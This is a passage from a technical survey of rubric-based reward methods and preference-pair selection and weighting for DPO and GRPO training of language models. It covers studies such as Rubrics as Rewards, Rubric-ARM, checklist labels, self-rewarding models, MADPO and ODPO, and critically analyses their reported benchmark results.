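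The exact weights may not matter much. In another HealthBench experiment, policies trained on rubrics without category labels scored 38.8%, while those trained with the labels scored 37.2%. Using only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the range of criteria seems to matter more than their weights.

A weighted sum also lets a response make up for a serious failure with several minor successes. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes formulas that prevent this. Some developers give a reward only if the response meets every criterion. Others check the reasoning only after confirming that the final answer is correct, or give the whole response 0 if it fails a safety criterion. In the rice example, an all-or-nothing rule would give both responses 0, so they would still tie. A safety rule would reduce B to 0 for its unsafe reheating advice and leave A at 0.75.

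Dividing by the total weight puts every prompt's score on the same scale, whether its rubric has seven criteria or twenty. This matters for methods that compare scores or score gaps across prompts, but not for GRPO, which already rescales the scores for each prompt.

### Implicit aggregation: letting the judge decide

In *implicit aggregation* the judge reads the whole rubric, with its category labels, and returns one number:

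r(x, y) = f(x, y, {d1, …, dk})

The function f is the judge itself, and d1 to dk are the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. For the rice question, a judge might weigh the missing reheating advice more heavily than the missing storage time, and rate A 8 and B 7.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in the main experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Compared with training on plain 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms. It also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but easier to trust, because answers are checked against a key rather than graded by another judge with a rubric. Implicit aggregation had a small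 advantage over ratings based on a reference answer.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle, and a judge that sees all the criteria together can account for how they interact. Implicit aggregation also needs fewer judgments. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so explicit aggregation needs about 120 verdicts per prompt, while implicit aggregation needs 16 ratings. The drawback is that a developer can't see which criterion lowered a response's score. Responses can also still tie, since the scale has only ten values.

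The criteria still have to suit the prompt. Training on one generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", worked less well than training on a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic list missing requirements and common mistakes.

### Using the judge's confidence to break ties

Another way to reduce ties keeps the weighted sum but replaces its yes/no verdicts with finer numbers. When a language model answers "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to each word before choosing one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use the difference between these probabilities as the grade for the criterion:

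dj = P(true) − P(false)

The grade ranges from −1 for a certain no to 1 for a certain yes. Suppose the judge gives every clear yes in the rice example a probability of 95%, for a grade of 0.9. Response A tells the reader to eat the rice "soon", and the judge gives a 30% chance that this counts as stating how long it keeps, for a grade of −0.4. Response B doesn't mention reheating at all, so it gets a 5% chance and a grade of −0.9. The scores are then

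- A: (3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.575
- B: (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.45

A now wins because it came closer to meeting the criterion it missed. But the probabilities measure how sure the judge is, not how serious the omission is, and a judge could be completely certain about a trivial fault.

Jiang and colleagues tested this scoring on response pairs from two instruction-following benchmarks. On InfoBench, yes/no sums ordered 312 of 488 pairs correctly and left 140 tied. Using probabilities raised the number correct to 408, compared with about 382 if the ties were broken by coin flips. On IFBench, probabilities raised the number correct from 255 to 315 of 444 pairs, but coin flips would give about 312, so the judge's confidence added almost nothing there.

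Jiang and colleagues instead replaced all the probabilities with random ones. This made many correct verdicts wrong, and they concluded that the judge's confidence is meaningful. The coin-flip comparison is a fairer test of tie-breaking, and it supports their conclusion on one of the two benchmarks.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

A prompted model may write criteria that its judge can't apply reliably. Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains the two to work together. Both start as Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and first learn to imitate example rubrics and judgements. Training then alternates between two phases:

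1. The rubric writer stays fixed and writes a rubric for each preference pair. The judge compares the two responses using the rubric, and earns a reward if its verdict matches the known preference. A further reward encourages it to address every criterion before deciding.
2. The judge stays fixed and the rubric writer learns. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if it leads the judge to the correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

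The preference data provide the reward in both phases, so nobody has to label rubrics as good or bad. Xu and colleagues train the judge first because an unreliable judge makes it hard to tell which rubrics are useful. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on a set of reward-model benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%. The judge from *OpenRubrics*, which learned only by imitation, averaged 70.1%. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9% when Xu and colleagues only prompted it to write rubrics and judge.

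Rubric-ARM's judge compares two responses, so scoring a single response requires another to compare it with. For online training, Xu and colleagues have the policy write a baseline response by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares each sampled response with this baseline twice, once in each order, because judges sometimes favour whichever response comes first. A response scores 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. For offline training, the policy writes two responses per prompt, and Xu and colleagues keep the pair for DPO only if the judge picks the same response in both orders.

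Rubric-ARROW, the system that Jiang and colleagues built around their probability-based grades, scores each response separately. It alternates between training the rubric writer and training the judge. During its training phase, the judge scores both responses several times and earns a reward for each score of the preferred response that is above the other response's average. Separate scoring is harder than comparison. With GPT-4.1 mini writing rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging, average accuracy was 71.3% for comparisons and 42.1% for separate scores. Ties probably explain much of the gap. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, though, the two methods were less than two points apart.

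Both groups used their systems to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The baselines include Skywork, a conventional reward model, and RM-R1, a judge that reasons before giving a verdict. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and the AlpacaEval win rates include an adjustment for length:

| Training method and source of reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
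| No further training | 77.3 | 36.2 |
| **Offline** | | |
| DPO, Skywork | 76.0 | 41.5 |
| DPO, *OpenRubrics* judge | 79.5 | 41.3 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| Repeated rounds of DPO, Rubric-ARM | 80.8 | 44.0 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 45.7 |
| **Online** | | |
| GRPO, Skywork | 77.9 | 45.6 |
| GRPO, RM-R1 | 78.4 | 42.7 |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 81.0 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 49.3 |

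Rubrics helped most clearly on IFEval, where they added about three points while Skywork added almost nothing or slightly lowered the score. This makes sense because hard rules restate the kind of instruction that IFEval checks. On AlpacaEval, Rubric-ARM is one point ahead of Skywork after DPO but slightly behind after GRPO. The offline Skywork result comes from earlier work, so differences in the training setup may explain some of the gap.

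Online training improved IFEval scores little more than DPO had. On AlpacaEval, it helped both rubric systems, and Rubric-ARROW gained the most, at 3.6 points. These results are for one fairly small policy, so they don't show how much a stronger model would gain.

### Rubrics learned from 70 preference pairs

The systems above use thousands of preference pairs to train a judge. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, leave the judge's weights alone and learn only the text of a rubric. Their method, developed at Alibaba and Ant Group, works as follows:

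1. A language model reads one preference pair and proposes criteria that explain why the chosen response is better.
2. A judge applies the criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
3. After every ten pairs, an algorithm selects a varied set from all the criteria so far and drops near-duplicates.
4. The process stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new. The model then groups the surviving criteria under five headings.

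To recognise near-duplicates, the algorithm converts each criterion to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the set of n criteria with the highest *coding rate*:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

The columns of E are the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant is larger when the embeddings point in different directions. If each embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of ½ log 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, but adding a criterion with a perpendicular embedding raises it to 1.10, so the algorithm chooses that criterion over the copy.

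Learning stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues then measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models:

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as judge, no rubric | 74.37% |
| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B, trained on 26 million pairs | 78.20% |
| Qwen3-8B with the Arena-Hard judge prompt | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B with the learned rubric | 80.91% |
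| Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.50% |

The judge with 70 preference pairs beat a reward model with 26 million, but the comparison overstates the rubric's contribution. Qwen3-8B already scored 74.37% without any pairs, so the rubric mostly helped it apply what it had learned in training. A human-written judge prompt for Arena-Hard, which used no preference pairs, also beat the first Skywork model. The second Skywork model was well ahead of both, so large preference datasets can still produce a better scorer. Running the learned rubric also takes more compute, because Xie and colleagues rely on repeated judgements, such as a vote among five, for its best results.

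The testing and revision in the second step improved the rubrics. With the larger Qwen3-32B as judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 82.27% with the full procedure and 79.84% when the model wrote each set of criteria in a single attempt.

Xie and colleagues used the same rubric for every prompt and it worked well, whereas the generic list in *Rubrics as Rewards* did poorly. Xie and colleagues had tested their criteria against real preferences, and their judge compared responses to mostly general prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* used an untested list to score answers to specialised medical and scientific questions, where the important criteria are often particular facts. Xie and colleagues warn that rubrics learned from general chat may miss what matters in specialised fields.

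The learned rubric was also useful for training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 57.0% on Arena-Hard after DPO on pairs that the judge had labelled with the rubric, compared with 50.3% after DPO on Skywork's labels. These win rates are adjusted for style, including response length and formatting. Without the adjustment, Skywork's labels led to a slightly higher win rate, 55.1% compared with 54.2%.

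### Combining rubric scores with other rewards

A rubric can supply part of the reward while automatic checks supply the rest. A program can check a word limit or a mathematical answer more reliably than a judge can, so the rubric can be kept for qualities that no program can test. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubric scores for open-ended questions. Training on both worked better than training on either alone. A rubric can also supplement an automatic check on the same problem, for example by penalising a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

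Combining a rubric with a reward model is more awkward because the two use different scales. A normalised rubric score lies between 0 and 1, while a reward model's scores have no fixed range. Suppose a reward model gives two responses 4.1 and 1.3, and a rubric gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the scores produces 4.6 and 2.2, so the first response wins and the rubric has little effect. But suppose the standard deviation across all responses to the prompt is 2 for the reward model and 0.2 for the rubric. The first response is then 1.4 standard deviations higher on the reward model, and the second is 2 standard deviations higher on the rubric. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding would make the second response win. The scale a developer chooses for each score can therefore decide which response the policy learns to prefer.

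## How are scores used to build, select and weight preference pairs?

The simplest way to use a single score per response is to make preference pairs. A developer samples several responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them, and labels the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The developer then trains the policy on these pairs with standard DPO.

Sampling more responses widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the gap averages 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 2.3 with five and 3.5 with sixteen. A wider gap makes the chosen response more likely to be better, but choosing the extremes also selects for large scoring errors. If random errors cause half the variance in the scores, they account for half of the average gap. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Less is More*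 that pairs made this way with one strong reward model could still be ambiguous under another of similar quality.

### Checklist scores as preference labels

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made DPO pairs from rubric scores. Their checklists are rubrics of yes/no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The procedure is:

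1. Four small Qwen2.5 models answer 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads these answers and writes a checklist of the ways in which a response to each instruction could fail.
3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction.
4. The 72B model grades each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does so 25 times, and the average is the grade. If a program can check the requirement exactly, its result (0 or 100) counts for half.
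5. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen one.
6. Only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one question go into training.

One response to a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish was correct, and the other was gibberish in several languages. The 72B judge gave both responses 100 without a checklist, but gave the correct translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0 when it had one.

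The last step can favour pairs with no clear winner. In the rice example above, each answer meets a requirement that the other misses, so the pair would count as highly informative even though the total scores are equal. Grades from 0 to 100 would rarely tie exactly, but a tiny difference would then decide which answer is labelled as preferred.

Early policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, contain no off-topic material, and use a suitable tone. They gave this requirement the maximum weight.

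They compared checklists with other sources of labels for the same policy. InFoBench and FollowBench, like IFEval, test whether a model follows the constraints in an instruction. The Arena-Hard win rates adjust for style and the AlpacaEval ones for length:

| Source of DPO labels | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
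| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The last two rows use the same judge and number of samples, so they isolate the effect of the checklist. The checklist added about 4 to 8 points on every benchmark. The comparison with reward models is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Skywork's labels worked better on both tests of open-ended chat, but they lowered the policy's scores on IFEval and FollowBench. Checklists were the only source that lowered none of the five scores, although the IFEval result hardly changed.

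Learning from a much larger model doesn't explain these gains by itself. When the policy simply imitated the 72B model's answers, its IFEval score dropped to 64.1. Checklist quality also mattered. When the 72B model wrote the checklists from the instruction alone, without any answers, the policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3.

Grading was the slowest step, taking about four days on eight H100 GPUs, compared with three hours for DPO. Using five samples per grade instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half. IFEval and InFoBench scores stayed about the same, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

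### Combining an entailment score with a judge's score

*RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) combines two scorers with different weaknesses to train models that explain the answers to exam questions. One is a small network that estimates the probability that an explanation entails, or logically implies, the correct answer. A model can score well on it by just repeating the answer. The other is an LLM judge that rates each explanation from 1 to 5 and may favour long, fluent text.

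Their method, Hybrid-DPO, rescales the rating to between 0 and 1 and combines it with the entailment score in one of two ways. The first averages the two scores. The second multiplies them, subtracts a small penalty for length, and assigns zero to any explanation that covers too little of the correct answer. Suppose a snippet that repeats the answer has an entailment score of 1.0 and a rescaled rating of 0.25, while a fuller explanation has 0.5 and 0.6. The snippet has the higher average, 0.625 to 0.55, but the fuller explanation has the higher product, 0.30 to 0.25.

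Bao and colleagues also put weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two scores in the product. Together these weights only multiply every product by 0.21, so they can't make one score matter more than the other. They do shrink the score gaps between explanations, and Hybrid-DPO drops pairs with a gap below 0.05, which helps explain why the product version keeps two to four times fewer pairs.

Entailment scores rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. This is weak evidence, because the same entailment network labelled the training pairs and measured the results. The comparisons with single scorers are more useful, and here they are for one biology course:

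| Training | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| DPO, judge's rating only | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| DPO, entailment score only | – | 0.14 |
| Hybrid-DPO | 0.32 | 0.18 |

For LLaMA-2, the judge's rating alone produced most of the gain. For Qwen3, combining the scores worked better than using either one alone, but not as well as skipping DPO.

In a separate check, GPT-4o mini compared pairs of explanations. It chose explanations from the Hybrid-DPO version of Qwen3 over those from the earlier version 95 times out of 100. It also chose its own over the Hybrid-DPO version's 95 times out of 100. Bao and colleagues attribute the second result to a bias towards longer text, but GPT-4o mini's explanations may also have been better.

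### When the policy scores its own responses

The policy can grade its own responses, which removes the need for a separate scorer. Yuan and colleagues introduced this approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model generates several responses to each prompt, grades them, and trains on the resulting preferences. The updated model then repeats the process, so both the responses and the grading change each round.

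One might expect errors to build up until the model collapses. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x)

With a beta of 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If three responses start at 50%, 30% and 20%, they move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round and to 98%, 2% and 0.1% after three. Repeated rounds therefore move nearly all the probability to the response that was most likely at the start, even if it is wrong.

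Fu and colleagues use a policy's *condition number*, κ, to measure how far the policy is from settling. This is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response, averaged over prompts. In the example, κ falls from 2 to 1.02. It can be much larger for a real model. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, κ is about 38,000.

Their first theorem concerns a single round. They count a prompt as a failure if the new policy gives its own most likely response a probability of 50% or less. In the hardest cases, the share of failures is at least on the order of

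√(κ₀ log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the starting condition number, |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and n is the number of training examples. A policy with a high κ₀ therefore can't count on one round. Over many rounds, however, the effect of κ₀ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n. This result assumes that the most likely response keeps a minimum probability and a clear lead throughout.

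The theorems explain how self-rewarding can become stable, but they don't show that responses get better, since the "optimal" response is just the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. They also don't cover a model that judges its responses against a rubric, which could add information that the probabilities lack.

### Selecting pairs by score gap and implicit gap

Developers have to select among preference pairs when a scorer can label more than they want to train on. The score gap estimates how much better the chosen response is, and the implicit gap measures how strongly a model already favours it. Three papers from 2025 give conflicting rules for selecting pairs with these gaps.

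*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. DPO makes only small updates on pairs that the policy already orders confidently, so dropping those pairs mainly saves computation.

A new policy matches its reference model, so its implicit gap is zero for every pair. Qi and colleagues therefore compute the gaps with another model already trained with DPO. They also rank pairs from the lowest to the highest signed gap, which puts pairs that this model orders opposite to their labels first. If the model's ordering matched 80% of the labels, the lowest 10% of gaps would all belong to pairs where it didn't match. Some of these would be hard cases and others labelling mistakes.

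Qi and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on a selected 10% of each of four datasets. Its AlpacaEval win rates were 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%, and matched or beat those from the full datasets. But the random 10% also came within 1.3 points of the full dataset each time, and beat it once, so a large part of the data was redundant with either selection.

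Deng and colleagues favour pairs in which both gaps are large. They reason that noisy labels weaken what a model learns, and that a large gap makes a wrong label less likely. They train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs to obtain the implicit gaps, and take the score gaps from a Skywork reward model. After converting each gap to a rough probability that the label is correct, they combine the two:

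P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If both probabilities are 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other is 0.2, it is only 0.69. The formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors, and the gaps were indeed only weakly correlated.

To compare selection rules, Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs chosen by each one. The datasets contain Reddit summaries (TL;DR), conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), and general prompts (UltraFeedback). GPT-4 judged the win rates:

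| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest score gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Score gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Highest combined probability | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Each gap used alone failed to beat random selection on one of the three datasets, but combining them worked well on all three. Pairs with implicit gaps near zero did worse than random pairs every time, which is evidence against selecting the hardest pairs.

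The combined rule also improved best-against-worst pairing. Llama 3 8B Instruct went through three rounds of DPO, each with new responses to 20,000 prompts. Keeping only 5,000 pairs per round raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%.

A third rule combines a large score gap with a small implicit gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from the fact that the two gaps are equal at the optimum, so the difference between them shows how much the policy has left to learn. They call their measure *alignment potential*:

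alignment potential = |score gap| − |implicit gap|

The absolute values protect against scoring errors. In one pair, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy scored the right one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the difference would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the mislabelled pair would be among the first selected. With them, the difference is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3.

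DPO's implicit reward is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues replace it with beta times the average log-probability per token, a quantity from a related method called SimPO. This departs from the theory behind the measure, because the formula for the optimum doesn't imply that gaps in this quantity should equal score gaps. Beta also needs tuning to make the two comparable.

Training on the top 40% of pairs by alignment potential still beat training on a random 40%. The gain on AlpacaEval was 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemma 2 9B, the two models tested. When Huang and colleagues later compared alignment potential with selection by score gap alone, on newly generated prompts, it added 2.6 to 2.9 points for Llama but at most 0.6 for Gemma.

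### Weighting pairs instead of dropping them

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, keeps every pair and multiplies its DPO loss by a weight. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data. If h is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the weight is

w(h) = σ(c × h) / σ(h)

The coefficient c is above 1 when the gap is smaller than a threshold τ and below 1 when it is larger, so MADPO strengthens subtle preferences and weakens obvious ones.

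In the earlier example, 65 of 100 people chose A over B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.62. If c is 2, each vote for A has a weight of 1.19 and each vote for B has a weight of 0.64. The weighted totals are then 77.5 for A and 22.5 for B, and the loss is lowest at an implicit gap of log(77.5/22.5), or 1.24. This is twice the score gap, in line with Rho's proof that the optimal implicit gap is c times the score gap.

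This depends on having votes for both responses in a pair. With a single label per pair, the weighted loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, just as in ordinary DPO. The weight changes how quickly the policy learns from a pair but doesn't set a gap at which learning stops.

MADPO also uses a weight of 1 whenever h is −τ or lower, to guard against labels that contradict the reward model. Otherwise, with h at −10 and c at 0.25, the weight would be about 1,700, and one mislabelled pair could dominate training.

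Rho tested MADPO on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An LLM judge compared each pair of summaries in both orders. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, but by only 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts beta for each batch and mostly samples pairs with implicit gaps near a chosen value. Strengthening the small-gap pairs produced most of the improvement.

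### Where the rules agree and conflict

Two sizes of score gap and two sizes of implicit gap give four kinds of pair. In this table the chosen response is ahead on both measures, and MADPO's threshold lies between the two score gaps:

| Score gap | Implicit gap | Qi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (3) | Small (0.2) | Keep | Highest priority (2.8) | Medium priority | Weaken |
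| Large (3) | Large (2.5) | Drop | Low priority (0.5) | Highest priority | Weaken |
| Small (0.5) | Small (0.2) | Keep | Low priority (0.3) | Lowest priority | Strengthen |
| Small (0.5) | Large (2.5) | Drop | Lowest priority (−2.0) | Medium priority | Strengthen |

The selection rules conflict most over pairs whose explicit and implicit reward gaps are both large. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the policy has already learned the pair, while Deng and colleagues take it to mean that two sources agree the label is correct. These views are less contradictory than they look, because the implicit gaps come from different models. Huang and colleagues use the policy before DPO, so the gap measures what the policy already prefers. Deng and colleagues use a small model trained on part of the same dataset, so the gap is more like a second label.

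Both of those rules give low priority to pairs that the scorer and the model rank in opposite orders by wide margins. Qi and colleagues' rule selects such pairs first. Avoiding them seems safer when an imperfect scorer supplied the labels.

Rho's MADPO results are harder to reconcile with the others. On Reddit summaries, Deng and colleagues found that training on pairs with score gaps near zero worked worse than training on random pairs, yet MADPO gained most from strengthening small-gap pairs in data from the same source. One possible reason is that MADPO's weights never reach 2 and its policy still trains on the clear pairs, which Deng and colleagues removed in their test. MADPO's reward model also learned from the same human labels, while Deng and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model. Nobody has compared all four rules on the same data and policy.

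### Putting the score in the prompt

Selection and weighting by gap both ignore how good the responses are in absolute terms. The method in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* brings this information back by changing the prompts. Suppose two responses score 9 and 8. The method turns them into two training pairs:

- The prompt includes an instruction to write a response with a score of 9, and the response that scored 9 is the chosen one.
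- The prompt includes an instruction to write a response with a score of 8, and the response that scored 8 is the chosen one.

DPO then runs on both pairs. A good rejected response with a score of 8 is now a positive example of that score, so training is less likely to suppress it. If a response with a score of 3 beats one with a score of 2, the policy learns the winning response as an example of a 3. After training, the developer adds an instruction to write a response with a score of 10.

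Using GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, this method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 20.9% to 31.2%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary DPO. Applying the method to half of the data still gave 29.6%, so the larger number of pairs wasn't the main cause. The trained policy's win rate also varied with the score requested in the prompt, from 28.7% for an 8 to 25.6% for a 6. On six academic benchmarks, however, the method's average accuracy was within a point of ordinary DPO's for every model tested.

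GPT-4's scores may explain only part of the gain. In the experiment mentioned earlier that replaced them with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, the win rate was 32.6%, slightly higher than with GPT-4's scores, though the Arena-Hard result was lower, at 28.3 compared with 30.1. That policy had seen only the preference labels, so much of the improvement must come from training on several levels of quality rather than from what GPT-4's scores add to the labels.

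## How can the score gap between two responses enter the loss?

The methods above use scores to choose, weight or label pairs, but they still train on DPO's loss. A developer can also put the score gap into the loss itself. Two numbers per pair are enough to write the main versions: the implicit gap, g, and the scaled score gap, s. The scaled score gap is the score gap multiplied by a constant η (eta), which converts the scorer's arbitrary units into the units of the implicit reward. DPO uses only g:

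DPO loss = −log σ(g)

The loss can include s in two main ways. A developer can subtract it from g as an *offset*, so the chosen response must be further ahead before the loss becomes small, or use it as a *target*, so the loss is lowest when g equals s.

### Subtracting the gap as an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the first approach. Their loss, ODPO, is

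−log σ(g − Δ), where Δ = α × f(score gap)

The function f increases with the score gap, and α scales the offset. When α is zero, ODPO is the same as DPO.

The formula follows from another interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, which adds random noise to each implicit reward. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. Then σ(g) is the probability that the chosen response has the higher total, and σ(g − Δ) is the probability that its total is higher by more than Δ. ODPO maximises the second probability.

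Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm of the score gap as f, so a gap of 1 gives an offset of 0 and a smaller gap gives a negative offset. Before training, when g is 0, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. ODPO's weight is 0.67 for a score gap of 2, 0.5 for a gap of 1 and only 0.09 for a gap of 0.1. The logarithm therefore weakens training on nearly equal pairs more than it strengthens training on clearly unequal ones.

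The first ODPO experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave negative reviews a score between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones a score between 1.5 and 2, so two positive reviews could differ by at most 0.5, and such pairs always had a negative offset. DPO learns as much from a label that ranks a 98% positive review above a 97% positive one as from any other label, while ODPO learns almost nothing from it.

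Since an offset also affects how far the policy moves, Amini and colleagues compared the methods across 14 values of beta. They identified the Pareto frontier, the set of results for which no other result was both more positive and closer to the starting model. ODPO produced all the frontier results with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. In a similar test on toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the difference was much smaller.

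The advantage was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the scores were human ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five settings of sampling randomness. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons, an average of 54%.

Ignoring trivial differences can't be the whole reason for ODPO's gains. In the film-review test, Amini and colleagues also tried the raw score gap as the offset, which is never negative, and this beat DPO too. But using the raw gap moved the policy further from the starting model. At a reward of about 0.8, the KL divergence was 0.4 with the logarithm and about 1 without it.

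An offset can also come from comparing preferences, without numerical scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a labeller whether A is better than B by more than C is better than D. If so, the implicit gap between C and D becomes the offset for A and B. The labeller doesn't need a consistent scale, and C and D can answer a different prompt from A and B.

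If training could adjust both gaps, it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, so Chittepu and colleagues treat the weaker gap as a constant in each update. They also limit its size, and compute it with a slowly changing copy of the policy because the loss otherwise fluctuates and can explode. Training takes 1.24 times as long as with DPO.

Tests of the method on Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback used the dataset's scores only to decide which preference in each comparison was stronger. When every pair appeared equally often as the stronger one, the policy's implicit reward ranked held-out responses about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline. It also beat a version of DPO that used the score gaps directly as offsets. Picking comparisons at random, which makes strong preferences appear more often, gave lower ranking accuracy but better generated text,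 so a developer may have to choose which to prioritize.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets larger offsets for pairs that the policy already separates widely. Because these offsets use nothing from outside the policy, they add no new information about how much better one response is than the other.

### Matching the gap as a target

The simplest target is a squared error. Fisch and colleagues call the method reward distillation, and its loss is

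(g − s)²

They prove that this loss leads to the right policy under strong conditions. Suppose the training pairs cover every possible response to every prompt, the reference model gives each response some probability, and all scores are finite. Then a policy that minimises the squared error also maximises the standard objective. The proof is short:

1. The optimal policy's implicit gaps equal the score gaps, so its loss is zero.
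2. Any other policy that minimises the loss must also have a loss of zero, so its implicit gaps are the same on every pair.
3. Equal gaps on every pair fix the ratio between any two probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the two policies must be identical.

This result doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can train on any two responses that a scorer has graded, without anyone labeling the pairs. The scorer can be much larger than the policy.

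Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which Nvidia first used to train Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, has the same target but measures the error differently. It converts both gaps into probabilities and computes the KL divergence between them:

σ(s) log[σ(s) / σ(g)] + (1 − σ(s)) log[(1 − σ(s)) / (1 − σ(g))]

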